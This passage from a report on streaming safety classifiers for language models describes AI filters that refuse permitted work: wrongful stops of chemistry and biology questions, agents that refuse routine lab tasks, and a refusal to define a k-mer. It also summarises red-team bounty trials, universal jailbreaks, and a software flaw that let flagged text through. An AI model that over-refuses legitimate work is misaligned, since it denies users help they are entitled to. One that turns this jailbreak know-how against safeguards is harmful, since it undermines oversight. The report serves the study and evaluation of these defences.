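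The false-positive rates in the table are also too high for a service where harmful exchanges are rare. Zibakhsh, Aghazadeh and Koushanfar (2026), in *Run One, Get Two*, reran the smallest Qwen3Guard-Stream on the same 813 answers, with its threshold set to limit the share of harmless answers it flagged. At a limit of 5%, it caught 84.7% of the harmful answers. Lowering the limit to 1% reduced that to 61.0% and increased the median delay after the start of the harm from 7 tokens to 17. Even at 1%, a service with one harmful answer in 1,000 would stop about sixteen harmless answers for each harmful one it stopped.

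### Whether a forecast is the more "prior" restraint

Both kinds of classifier impose a prior restraint on the rest of the answer, but on different grounds. A boundary detector stops an answer because it already contains something harmful, much as the judge in *Kingsley* acted on booklets he had in front of him. A forecaster may stop an answer before it contains anything harmful, which is closer to the order in *Near* against newspapers not yet written.

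Chief Justice Burger's complaint about speculation also applies to StreamGuard. Its speculation is indirect because it learned from continuations by Llama and Qwen models, regardless of which model it later protects. A cautious model might have finished the sentence about the compound with a refusal, but the filter would judge the unfinished sentence partly by what less cautious models tend to write.

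The legal objection to speculation is that it suppresses too much lawful speech, and the experiments give only weak support for that objection in AI filters. On XSTest, the largest forecaster and the largest boundary detector performed almost equally. The middle-sized forecaster did worse than the middle-sized boundary detector, at 6.0% against 4.9%, while the smallest forecaster did better than the smallest boundary detector.

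How the forecaster treats uncertainty matters more. When the researchers trained it to predict the worst sampled continuation instead of the average, it stopped 95.1% of harmful answers on time, but its false positives on XSTest rose from 4.5% to 6.8%. In the chemistry example, where four of the sixteen continuations were bad, that change would raise the target from 0.25 to 1. When they used the mildest continuation, false positives fell to 4.1%, but it stopped only 82.5% of harmful answers on time. An operator worried about nerve agents might reasonably accept the worst-continuation setting, but few would want it for everyday subjects.

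When a service streams text without delay, a forecaster may stop an answer before a slur reaches the user, whereas a boundary detector cannot, because the slur itself is the boundary it detects. The legal comparison obscures this advantage of forecasting. But if the service holds text back briefly, a boundary detector can catch the slur before delivery without having to predict it.

### Releasing one sentence at a time

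SentGuard holds each sentence of an answer until a classifier has checked it. To train the classifier, Yu and colleagues built StreamSafe, a set of 62,000 complete and partial conversations. They cut harmful answers off at many points near the first unsafe sentence so that the classifier would learn to recognize the change from harmless to harmful.

Training the classifier on partial answers as well as complete ones raised the share of harmful answers it caught within two sentences from 61% to 89% on WildGuard's test set. This agrees with Li and colleagues' finding, even though the labels and the unit of text were different.

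Across five benchmarks, SentGuard caught 90.5% of harmful answers within two sentences and wrongly flagged an average of 7.41% of harmless ones. The false-positive rate ranged from about 4.5% on WildGuard's test set to 15.2% on Safe-RLHF. The two sentences are counted from the start of the answer, so users could still have seen harmful text from some of the answers it caught. If the harm began in the first sentence and the classifier flagged the second, the user would already have received the first. The release rule depends on the classifier's accuracy, whereas the pattern filter that Frost describes is exact but narrow.

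The more novel result concerns speed. Suppose an answer has $n$ chunks, each taking $c$ seconds to generate and $g$ seconds to check. Yu and colleagues compare a single check at the end, "blocking" checks that pause the model after every chunk, and parallel checks that run while the model writes the next chunk. Their average answer had 160 tokens in 16 chunks, and a check took 36 milliseconds. If the model generates 50 tokens a second, each 10-token chunk takes 0.2 seconds to generate.

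| Method | Time to the complete answer | Result | First chunk visible after |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check at the end | $nc + g$ | 3.24 s | 3.24 s |
| Blocking checks | $n(c + g)$ | 3.78 s | 0.24 s |
| Parallel checks | $nc + g$, if $g \le c$ | 3.24 s | 0.24 s |

Parallel checking finishes as early as a single check at the end, and the user can start reading three seconds sooner. This advantage grows with the length of the answer. For a 1,000-token answer, a single check at the end would leave the screen empty for about 20 seconds, while parallel checks would still show the first chunk after 0.24 seconds.

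If the model writes faster than the classifier can check, the classifier falls behind. At 320 tokens a second, the model writes a chunk in only 31 milliseconds. Yu and colleagues put the extra delay at about 0.1 seconds, which is still barely noticeable, compared with 0.58 seconds for blocking checks.

These figures were calculated from replayed answers, not measured on a working service. Ten tokens is only seven or eight words, which is short for a sentence. A 30-token opening sentence would appear after about 0.64 seconds if checking it took no longer than checking ten tokens.

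The calculation also assumes that checking doesn't slow the model down, but whether it does depends on the hardware. When Zibakhsh and colleagues ran the small Qwen3Guard-Stream beside a model of the same size on one graphics card, the time per token rose by 84% to 89%. They reduced the increase to about 3.5% with a classifier that shares most of the main model's calculations. It caught 83.6% of harmful answers with a 5% allowance for false alarms, nearly as many as Qwen3Guard-Stream. Someone running a model at home would notice the difference in speed, but a large company can run the classifier on separate machines.

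### Judging the prompt, the whole answer or the stream

Few experiments directly compare different moments of intervention. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026) come closest in *FreoStream*. They tested small classifiers (0.6 billion parameters each) on attacks meant to trick a model into harmful answers and on harmless requests that sound sensitive. The classifiers protected OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the researchers used another OpenAI model, GPT-5, to judge whether each attack succeeded and whether each harmless request was refused unnecessarily. The figures are averages over four sets of attacks and four sets of harmless requests.

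| What the classifier judges | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt alone | 55.7% | 26.2% |
| The prompt and the complete answer | 30.3% | 17.1% |
| The answer as it streams | 17.2% | 28.4% |
| The stream, with a second check | 12.5% | 7.2% |

The first two rows use the same classifier, the version of Qwen3Guard that judges complete text. Reading the answer as well as the prompt reduced both kinds of error, as expected in theory when a classifier has more evidence. It did not reduce both in every test. The success rate of one set of attacks, which disguise both the question and the answer as a word game, rose from 69% to 73% when the classifier could read the answer. With a different classifier protecting DeepSeek's R1, reading the answer halved successful attacks but raised unnecessary refusals from 10.6% to 12.9%.

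Prompt screening may seem weak partly because datasets differ on what counts as an error. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* found that safety datasets disagree more about prompts than about answers. Its developers suspect that some datasets let doubtful prompts through and rely on the model to answer safely, while others block them. A prompt filter trained under one policy will appear to make errors when judged by the other, however accurately it classifies the prompt's content.

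The streaming classifier in the third row stopped more attacks than the one that read complete answers, but it also caused the most unnecessary refusals. Its developers trained it differently, so timing may not explain these results. Still, both are consistent with a filter that can end an answer at any of several hundred tokens. Wang and colleagues give the example of a filter that stops at the word "overdose" in an answer about preventing overdoses.

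FreoStream, the researchers' own system, reduces over-refusal by adding a second check. When the streaming classifier flags a token, a version of the same model with extra training predicts roughly how the answer will continue, reasons about the whole answer and judges whether it is safe. The filter stops the answer only if both the classifier and the second check judge it unsafe. Average over-refusal fell from 28.4% to 7.2%. The second check accounts for practically all of this drop, since the rate was 28.7% without it. It also overruled a few correct stops, so slightly more attacks succeeded with it (12.5%) than without it (12.0%).

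StreamGuard can stop an answer because of a forecast, while FreoStream uses its forecast to decide whether to continue an answer that its first classifier would have stopped. FreoStream's forecast is therefore less of a threat to harmless speech, because any harmless answer stopped after a wrong forecast would have been stopped anyway.

The second check can expose the user to more harmful text, because the main model keeps writing while the check runs. The check may write up to 1,024 tokens of its own before it reaches a verdict. If it took one second and the main model wrote 50 tokens a second, the user could read another 50 tokens, or nearly 40 words, of an answer that the filter was about to stop. Wang and colleagues report total running time, which does not measure how much harmful text reaches the user during the check. A service could prevent this exposure by holding back the text until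 the second check finishes, which would delay only users whose answers had triggered the first flag.

### Testing on the protected model's own answers

A classifier that does well on stored answers may do worse on the model it protects, because models differ in how they refuse, hedge and lead up to harmful material. Li, Wu and colleagues make this criticism of FineHarm and similar datasets, whose answers come from older models or from people. Their benchmark, StreamGuardBench, has 268,000 labelled pairs of prompts and answers. The prompts come from four safety datasets, and the answers come from ten open models that were current in 2025, five of which handle text and five text with images.

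The criticism seems justified. A probe trained on one model's answers and tested on another's usually did somewhat worse than a probe trained on the second model's own answers. For a Qwen model, training on answers from a larger Qwen model worked almost as well as training on its own, but training on answers from a Llama model worked noticeably worse. The largest losses were in the streaming score, which is most sensitive to small differences in how an answer opens. Training on a mix of answers from several models recovered much of the loss. An operator who changes the main model should therefore test the filter again, even if the filter hasn't changed.

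Kelp can also be used to compare blocking finished answers with stopping them midway, using the same probe. Without a filter, 16.5% of one model's answers to WildGuard prompts were harmful. The rate fell to 3.1% when the probe judged finished answers and to 2.0% when any token could trigger a block. A general helpfulness score fell from 7.74 out of 10 to 7.69 and 7.66 respectively. The probe added less than half a millisecond per token.

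However, this comparison makes streaming look better than it is. The researchers replaced every flagged answer with a standard refusal, so they did not count harm from text a user would have read before the stop. The helpfulness test consists of general tasks, so it is a poor measure of wrongful blocks on sensitive subjects.

A language model, Kimi-K2, produced most of the labels in StreamGuardBench, and the researchers checked its judgments against human ones while refining their rules. Other projects also rely on models for labels, often the same ones. StreamGuard was trained on the verdicts of a Qwen3Guard classifier, FreoStream took its token labels from another, and Zibakhsh and colleagues used a third to find where the harm began in their training data. If Qwen3Guard wrongly treats some subject as dangerous, classifiers that appear to be independent may all have learned the same mistake.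 The 813 answers with human labels are all harmful, so they can help reveal harmful answers that classifiers miss, but not harmless answers that they wrongly flag.

StreamGuardBench labels each answer as a whole, so it cannot show whether a stop came too early or too late. The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Ant Group, makes this objection to most safety benchmarks and notes that FineHarm's word labels rest on a rule of thumb. The report introduces SingStreamBench, which tests whether a filter avoids flagging a harmless opening and quickly flags harm once it appears. This is much closer to what an operator needs to know about the chemistry student's answer, but the benchmark has only 210 answers, so one answer can change a result by about half a percentage point.

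## Red-team trials and measurements on live traffic

Benchmarks built from stored answers leave out attackers who learn from each block, and few resemble ordinary traffic, where dangerous requests are rare. A company can study attackers by paying people to try to break its system (red-teaming), and ordinary users by counting what the filter flags in live traffic. Anthropic has published both kinds of measurement for two generations of its Constitutional Classifiers. Anthropic was testing its own product, but in 2026 outsiders also tested similar filters.

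### How the first system judged an unfinished answer

The system of January 2025 had one classifier for the prompt and another for the answer. The output classifier predicts after every token whether the whole answer will be harmful. To train it on an answer of $T$ tokens, Sharma and colleagues minimised

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}} + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}(y, p_t)$$

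Here $y$ is 1 if the whole answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't, and $p_t$ is the classifier's estimate of $y$ after $t$ tokens. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}$ is a penalty that grows as the estimate moves away from $y$. The other term, weighted by $\lambda$, continues to train the classifier on ordinary next-token prediction to preserve its language ability.

The obvious choice for $p_t$ is the score at token $t$ alone. But a service can't take back a stop, so the researchers gradually replaced that score with the running maximum, the highest score so far:

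$$p_t = \max_{s \le t} \sigma(z_s)$$

where $z_s$ is the raw score at token $s$ and $\sigma$ converts it to a number between 0 and 1. Suppose a harmless answer of 200 tokens scores 0.9 at token 20 and nearly zero everywhere else. With separate scores, training penalises one bad token out of 200. With the running maximum, it penalises the same mistake at token 20 and at each of the 180 tokens after it, which is much closer to what the user would lose. Training on the maximum from the start can be unstable, because only the highest-scoring token then teaches the classifier anything, so the researchers phased it in over the first three-quarters of training.

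Classifiers that read a text and gave a verdict in words were more accurate than classifiers that scored every token, both for prompts and for answers. The researchers used the classifier that gave verdicts in words for prompts, but kept the less accurate token scorer for answers because it made streaming simpler.

### The paid trial

A jailbreak is a prompting method that gets past a model's safeguards, and a universal jailbreak works on most of the questions in a subject. Anthropic concentrated on universal ones because making a weapon takes many steps. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a mathematical model in which an attacker completes a step 95% of the time with a fully detailed answer and 50% of the time with a half-detailed one. If a filter reduces four answers in ten to half detail, the chance of completing ten steps in a row falls from about 60% to about 7%. The calculation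 assumes that steps are independent and that attackers never recover from a mistake, so it probably exaggerates the protection.

For the trial, Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 took an active part. They tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for a reward of up to $15,000. The researchers put the total effort at over 3,000 hours, with a central estimate of 4,720. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. None of the 113 reports contained such answers to all ten questions. At the full level of detail, the most successful participant got answers to only six questions across all their reports.

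However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. The trial showed that a filter can be very hard to break, but this one was far too strict to use.

The researchers later ran a random tenth of the trial's prompts through different combinations of safeguards. With only the model's own safety training, about 14% of the attacks succeeded. Adding an input classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding the output classifier as well reduced it to 0.5%. Most of the reduction therefore came from screening prompts, but this was the prototype's input classifier, and one with a threshold loose enough for practical use might have stopped much less.

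The researchers traced one report of an apparent universal jailbreak to a mistake in the service's software, which let participants receive up to 128 more tokens, or nearly 100 words, after the output classifier had correctly flagged an answer. A company therefore has to test the software that stops flagged answers from reaching the user, as well as the classifier itself.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports one universal jailbreak from a bounty programme that tested this first generation, whereas the January paper reports none. Later testing may explain the difference, since the company opened a public demonstration on 3 February 2025 (The Decoder, 2025).

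### A version that people could use

Anthropic then built a cheaper version that covered only chemical weapons. In automated tests, it cut the success rate of attacks from 86% to under 5%. It raised the refusal rate on ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points, which was only about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

The effect on chemists was much larger than the average. In a sample of users' conversations about chemistry, the model itself refused 3.6% and the classifiers blocked a further 3.4%. The classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, but 26% of those in GPQA, a set written at doctoral level. The student who asks about a restricted pesticide would therefore probably be blocked more often in the last year of a degree than in the first. Larger classifiers made fewer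 of these mistakes at the same level of security, which suggests that the smaller ones were not good enough at chemistry.

Sharma and colleagues also measured how often the stop came too late. They took 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts, of which the system blocked 96.7%. When the output classifier blocked an answer, they cut it where the score first crossed the threshold and used a language model to judge whether the part already shown was harmful. It was in 117 cases, or 1.17% of all attempts. About 330 attempts got past the system, so counting only those would leave out a considerable part of the harmful text that reached attackers. The simulation also assumed that each stop took effect immediately, although the trial had shown that this was not guaranteed.

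### One classifier for the prompt and the answer

Further testing uncovered weaknesses in the two-classifier design. Some attacks exploited the fact that the output classifier never saw the prompt.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced both classifiers with an exchange classifier. It judges the prompt before the model writes anything, then judges each batch of answer tokens alongside the prompt as the model writes. The service can still block a plainly harmful prompt at once, or it can let a doubtful one through and decide once part of the answer is written. Some attacks that looked harmless in the prompt became recognisable once the answer had begun.

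The exchange classifier cost 50% more to run than the two classifiers it replaced. To reduce the cost, the researchers arranged two classifiers in a cascade. A small one checks every exchange and passes anything suspicious to a larger one, which decides whether to refuse it. The small classifier can flag exchanges readily because a false alarm uses some extra computation but doesn't block a harmless answer. In this version it escalated about 10% of traffic.

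Google DeepMind found a similar advantage independently. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested a cascade that screens prompts for help with cyberattacks. If $s$ is the score from a cheap probe, the cascade uses two thresholds:

$$\text{decision} = \begin{cases} \text{allow} & s \le \tau_1 \\ \text{ask a language model} & \tau_1 < s < \tau_2 \\ \text{block} & s \ge \tau_2 \end{cases}$$

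The cascade made fewer errors than either the probe or the language model alone when it consulted the language model on about 8% of prompts. In a separate comparison, a cascade did better than the language model alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. The margins of error were wide, and the researchers say their methods do little against attackers who adapt to the filter. Google has since drawn on this work to deploy probes in Gemini.

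Escalation takes time, and its effect on the user depends on where it happens. Google's cascade judges only prompts, so escalation delays the start of the answer. Anthropic's can also escalate while the answer is streaming, so the service must either hold text back or let the user keep reading during the check, as with FreoStream's second check. Cunningham and colleagues report how much computation the whole system uses but give no figures for either effect.

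### A probe that lets a harmless opening pass

In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the main model's internal activations at each token. The model computes these activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. Training the probe to act at the right time is hard because each training exchange has a single label, with none for individual tokens.

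Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem using two answers that share a harmless opening, only one of which later becomes harmful. The student's two possible answers, for example, might begin with the same two paragraphs on nerve enzymes before one turns into a synthesis route and the other into industrial history. Ordinary training labels those paragraphs harmful in the first case and harmless in the second, so it pushes the probe towards a score of 0.5 for harmless text.

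The researchers made two changes. They averaged the raw scores over the last 16 tokens, so that one odd token could not stop an answer. They then gave each position in an exchange a weight that rises steeply with its averaged score $\bar{z}_t$:

$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar{z}_t}}{\sum_s e^{\bar{z}_s}}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \sum_t w_t\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}(y, \sigma(\bar{z}_t))$$

Suppose the probe gives the shared opening a score of −4 and the synthesis route a score of 4. Each token in the opening then has about one three-thousandth the weight of a token in the route, so training hardly penalises the probe for calling the opening harmless. If the probe gives a score of 4 to part of the harmless answer, that part gets nearly all the weight and the penalty is severe. The severe penalty is fair because one false alarm would stop the user from getting the rest of the answer.

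Training pushed the first-generation classifier to predict from an answer's opening whether the full answer would be harmful. The newer method allows the classifier to wait until harmful content appears. It should therefore block many fewer harmless answers, although waiting can also let the first harmful words through, and averaging over 16 tokens may add a little delay.

On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the best probe let through about 1.4% of attacks, nearly as few as a separate classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model. The two made rather different mistakes, so combining their scores worked better than either alone. But the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests. The test also counted an attack as stopped if the flag came at any point in the answer, even after harmful text, so it produced no figure comparable to the 1.17% that Sharma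 and colleagues found.

### What changed between the systems

The production system runs the probe on every exchange. If the probe's score is high enough, the classifier built from Haiku 4.5 also scores the exchange. The final score is then a weighted average, 55% from the probe and 45% from the classifier.

Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems. They measured security by the number of high-risk vulnerabilities per thousand attempts. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that obtained answers to more than five of eight questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. They report costs relative to the original pair of classifiers.

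| System | Model it protected | Relative cost (%) | Vulnerabilities found | Per 1,000 attempts | Live traffic refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100.0 | 13 in 695,000 | 0.01871 | 0.073 |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 150.0 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.00885 | 0.038 |
| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.00878 | 0.036 |
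| Production system with probe | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.00505 | 0.050 |

The comparison between the top two rows is the most relevant to timing. When a single classifier judged the prompt and the answer together, refusals and the rate of discovered vulnerabilities both fell by about half. Changing the threshold alone could not have lowered both, so the classifier probably had better evidence. This agrees with the theory and with Wang and colleagues' benchmark results.

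These numbers are small, though. If the two systems were equally secure, the exchange classifier would still have had two or fewer of the 15 vulnerabilities about one time in four by chance, given its share of the attempts. Together, the three systems that judge exchanges had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, against 13 in 695,000 for the older design, and a gap like that would occur by chance only about one time in twenty. Both estimates assume that attempts are independent, which they aren't, since one attacker may make thousands and learn from each.

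There are also several confounds:

- **The protected models differ.** The researchers argue that the classifier matters much more than the model behind it, which is plausible for security. It is less convincing for refusals, because users of different models may ask different things.
- **The classifiers differ in size.** The old output classifier was a smaller model than the exchange classifier, so part of the gain may come from having a more capable reader for the answer.
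- **The bounty changed.** For the cascade and the production system, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, gave attackers sample questions with marking schemes, raised the top reward to $35,000 and paid less for attacks that worked on fewer questions. It also stopped charging attempts against a participant's credits, which could lower the rate per attempt simply by encouraging more attempts.
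- **The subject was always the same.** Every test concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so the results may not carry over to slurs or self-harm, where context matters more and one sentence can do the damage.

No bounty participant found an attack on the cascade that drew answers to all eight questions at the required level of detail, but expert attackers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks, using automated tools and considerable effort.

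### A month of live traffic

From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, Anthropic ran the production system as a shadow deployment, in which it scored real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without acting on it. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic and the system flagged 0.05%. Refusing every exchange the probe escalated would therefore have produced about 110 times as many refusals as refusing only those the system went on to flag.

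Anthropic describes the 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38% in January 2025, but that older figure came from a different filter, model and sample. Compared with the 0.073% in the table, the drop is about a third, and the production system refuses more than the exchange classifier or the cascade did. Its main improvement is that it uses much less compute, about 1% of what running the model takes by Anthropic's estimate.

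A shadow deployment also can't show how students or attackers would respond to a block, because it never blocks anyone.

A flag rate of 0.05% means 500 stops in every million exchanges. The paper doesn't report how many of the 500 are harmful. If, for illustration, 10 were, the other 490 stops, or 98%, would be mistakes. The filter would still have wrongly stopped fewer than one in 2,000 harmless exchanges. Both figures would be correct, so a company could cite the low one and its critics the high one.

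With 49 wrongful stops for each correct one, the filter is worthwhile under the decision rule for blocking if a harmful answer does more than 49 times as much damage as a wrongful block. That claim would be easy to defend for a step towards a nerve agent but hard to defend for an insult.

### Who receives the wrongful stops

The 490 people in the example are unlikely to be a random sample of users. If 1% of exchanges concern chemistry, biology or nuclear science and all the mistakes are among them, the filter wrongly stops 4.9% of harmless questions in those subjects, or about one in twenty.

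Outside tests suggest that the concentration can be far greater. In May 2026, *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on the same 141 requests about protein design. The requests came in similarly worded sets of three, with one about a harmless human protein, one about a protein from a dangerous germ, and one about either a toxin or a protein from a germ under special legal control. Outright refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6% across models. Refusal was much more likely through Anthropic's service than elsewhere, and nearly all of Anthropic's refusals gave the same reason. The researchers take this as a sign that the service applies a fixed policy, not that the model reasons case by case.

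A higher refusal rate did not mean that a model was better at separating risky requests from harmless ones. Grok 4.20 was the best at this but ranked only seventh for refusals. Claude Opus 4.7 was much worse at it than its predecessors and no better at detecting the risky requests. These figures are not directly comparable with Anthropic's 0.05%, because they mix the models' own refusals with those of filters and the requests are deliberately sensitive. They do show that an average over all traffic is of little use to a biologist.

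In *BioSecBench-Refusal*, Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents, which can open files and run analyses, on 61 routine tasks adapted from published biology and 46 invented tasks with a concealed hazard. Across 16 combinations of model and software, refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones. Most combinations refused routine tasks more often than hazardous ones.

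This seems to have happened because the filters reacted to words in the request. A routine task modelled on antivenom development, for example, might mention a toxin. The hazards were in attached data, so an agent could recognise them only by working on the task. With GPT-5.5, OpenAI's filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks, and the model itself declined only another 4%.

When the researchers asked agents to judge whether a task was safe instead of doing it, GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly refused 14.5% to 19.6% of the hazardous tasks, compared with 13% when asked to do the tasks. The improvement was small, and filters blocked so many tasks that the agents got to reason about few of them. Still, for this kind of request, blocking on the prompt means deciding before anyone has examined the evidence of danger.

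SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* found that models' scores on a similar test changed from one day to the next, apparently because companies were adjusting their safeguards. Any of these refusal rates may therefore be out of date.

### Outside attempts to break the filters

FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, tested the security of several companies' models in June and July 2026. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested each model with 1,000 attacks that software had assembled at random and 500 that an expert had designed. They called an attack universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the harmful requests in a subject. They found hundreds of universal attacks against xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol or Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which has its own classifiers. *Introducing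 the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates that finding a universal attack would cost under $300 for either of the first two models and over $14,000 for either of the other two.

The test evaluates each service as a whole, so it can't show whether a block came from the model's training, a check on the prompt or a check on the answer. Timm and colleagues recommend several layers, including filters on prompts and answers and monitors of the model's hidden reasoning and internal state, because an attack that gets past one layer may fail at another. They credit the strongest results to more than a year of work on such layers. They did not measure wrongful refusals.

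They also left out attacks that adapt to the target's responses, which can be particularly effective against the best-defended systems. In December 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that the time it needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours, but that every system it had tested was still vulnerable, according to UKTN's *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable, report finds* (2025). In February 2026, the institute announced an automated method that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The protection also tends to be narrow. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, the speaker says that breaking one model's safeguards took about five hours for a narrow category of biological misuse, and attributes the recent gains to targeted investment by companies, not to more capable models.

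## What deployed services do when a classifier fires

Many people encounter safety filters in products that one company has built on another company's model. The company that built the product has to decide what its users see when a classifier fires, within limits set by the model's vendor.

### The settings that vendors offer

Microsoft, Amazon and NVIDIA all let developers choose between holding text until a classifier has checked it and showing text while the check runs.

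Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's service for running OpenAI's models, by default buffers the answer, checks it and releases it in bursts. If a burst fails the check, the user never receives it but keeps the earlier ones. The asynchronous setting removes the buffer, so text arrives token by token and the filter's signal can come up to about 1,000 characters late. The user already has the flagged passage by then, so the application has to remove it if the developer wants it off the screen.

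Amazon Bedrock, a service that runs models from several companies, has a synchronous and an asynchronous mode. The synchronous mode, which is the default, checks one or more chunks before sending them. The asynchronous mode sends each chunk at once, scans it in the background, and blocks later chunks if the scan finds a problem. The exposure window depends on how fast the scan is. If a scan takes half a second and the model writes 50 tokens a second, the user receives about 25 more tokens, or about 19 words. Bedrock can mask personal details such as a phone number, but only in text it hasn't sent yet.

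NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, an open-source toolkit that developers run themselves, leaves more decisions to them. They set the size of each chunk, how much of the previous chunk the classifier sees again, and whether a chunk is sent before or after its check. The overlap helps the classifier catch a harmful sentence split across two chunks. If chunks are 200 tokens long and the model writes 50 tokens a second, checking first delays the first text by at least four seconds, while sending first lets the user receive about 150 words before the check finishes. With 20-token chunks, the delay and the amount of unchecked text both fall to a tenth, but the classifier runs ten times as often and has less new text to judge each time.

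| Service and setting | What the user can have when a block takes effect |
|---|---|
| Azure OpenAI, buffered | Earlier text that passed |
| Azure OpenAI, asynchronous | Earlier text and up to about 1,000 characters from the violation onwards |
| Bedrock, synchronous | Earlier chunks that passed |
| Bedrock, asynchronous | Everything sent before the scan finished |
| NeMo Guardrails, check first | Earlier chunks that passed |
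| NeMo Guardrails, send first | Earlier chunks and the whole of the failed one |

Microsoft and Amazon both make the slower setting the default, so a developer has to choose to expose users to unchecked text. Anthropic says the streaming classifiers are always on in Claude's API, the interface through which other companies' programs use its models. A developer who wants to hold text back can request the whole answer at once or buffer the stream in the application.

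### A refusal from Claude's API

Suppose a tutoring company's app passes the chemistry student's question to Claude Fable 5, a model that Anthropic released in June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a refusal that comes before any output has the web status code 200, the usual code for a successful request. The content is empty, and the stop reason field is "refusal". If the app checks only for errors, the student gets a blank reply and the company's monitoring shows no problem.

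Another field usually names the policy area that set off the classifier, and the area affects the bill:

| Category | What it covers | Charged when refused before any output? |
|---|---|---|
| cyber | Malware, attacks on software | No |
| bio | Dangerous laboratory methods and similar | Yes |
| frontier_llm | Help with developing competing AI models | Yes |
| reasoning_extraction | Requests to print the model's internal reasoning | Yes |
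| general_harms | Other breaches of the usage policy | No |

The student could also run into other kinds of refusal. When the model itself declines, its refusal arrives as ordinary text, while a request that fails the API's validation checks returns a real error, so the tutoring company needs separate code for each.

If the classifier fires partway through, the student may already have the two paragraphs on nerve enzymes. The stream ends with the same stop reason, and Anthropic tells developers to discard the partial text as incomplete. A program that was collecting the answer in the background can do this easily. An app that was showing the text as it arrived must either erase words the student has read or leave the fragment there with an explanation.

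The app also has to remove the refused turn from the conversation. It sends the earlier messages along with each new one, so the classifier will screen a flagged message again if it stays in the history. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026), in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, warn that sending the same request again triggers another block. A false alarm on the fortieth message of a student's revision session can therefore block the forty-first, even if the student has moved on to a new topic such as photosynthesis.

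### Paying for a blocked question

When Fable 5 came out, a refusal before any output was free and did not count against a customer's rate limit, according to the June 2026 version of Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*. Under the newer rules, every refusal counts against the limit, and Anthropic charges for refusals in three of the five categories. For a mid-stream refusal, it still charges for the prompt and the text already streamed.

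Anthropic says the charge is meant to disrupt large-scale attempts to bypass its safeguards. It applies the charge only in categories where it measured few false positives as of September 2026.

Fable 5 costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. A 1,000-token question refused under "bio" costs one cent, or 2.5 cents if the classifier fires after 300 tokens of the answer. Someone who tries a hundred rewordings by hand pays about a dollar, which won't deter anyone, but an operation that sends a million pays $10,000. The charge is a bigger problem for a biologist who has loaded 200,000 tokens of papers into the conversation, since each refusal costs $2 unless the service has cached the papers.

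In legal terms this is a small fine attached to a prior restraint, since the user loses the answer and pays for the question.

bede.im (2026), in *Asking open models about molecular biology*, describes a case of this kind. In September 2026 the blog's author and a colleague asked several models to research how saponin and an enzyme remove human cells from a patient's sample, so that a laboratory can study the microbes in it. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, and the refusal cost half as much as DeepSeek's complete answer, which cost five cents. The older Claude Opus 5 answered the question. The colleague, an expert on the method, gave that answer 75%, and gave 85% to the best answers from DeepSeek and Kimi, two models whose weights anyone can download.

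This was only one question with one grader. But if a freely downloadable model answers at least as well, the refusal prevented very little harm. The filter was also erratic, according to the blog. In a single week, Opus refused to define a *k*-mer (a short stretch of DNA sequence) but freely discussed the genomes of dangerous viruses.

### Handing the question to a weaker model

A developer can avoid showing the refusal by using a fallback model. On Claude's API, the developer can name up to three other models or let Anthropic choose one based on the refusal's category. The service then retries the request within the same call. If the refusal came before any output, the student waits a little longer and gets an answer from the weaker model.

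If the app is streaming the answer when a mid-stream refusal occurs, the text already sent stays, a marker records the switch, and the weaker model continues from the partial text. The student may see Fable 5's two paragraphs, then "To synthesise this compound, you would first need", then whatever the weaker model writes next. If the app asked for the answer in one piece, the service drops the partial text, and the weaker model starts from the beginning without seeing it.

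When a classifier stops a streamed answer, a fallback model can complete it, so the answer doesn't end mid-sentence as an interrupted one normally would. Anthropic's general advice to discard partial text therefore doesn't apply to a streamed answer completed this way. The fallback doesn't reduce the exposure window, because any harmful text shown before the stop stays on the screen.

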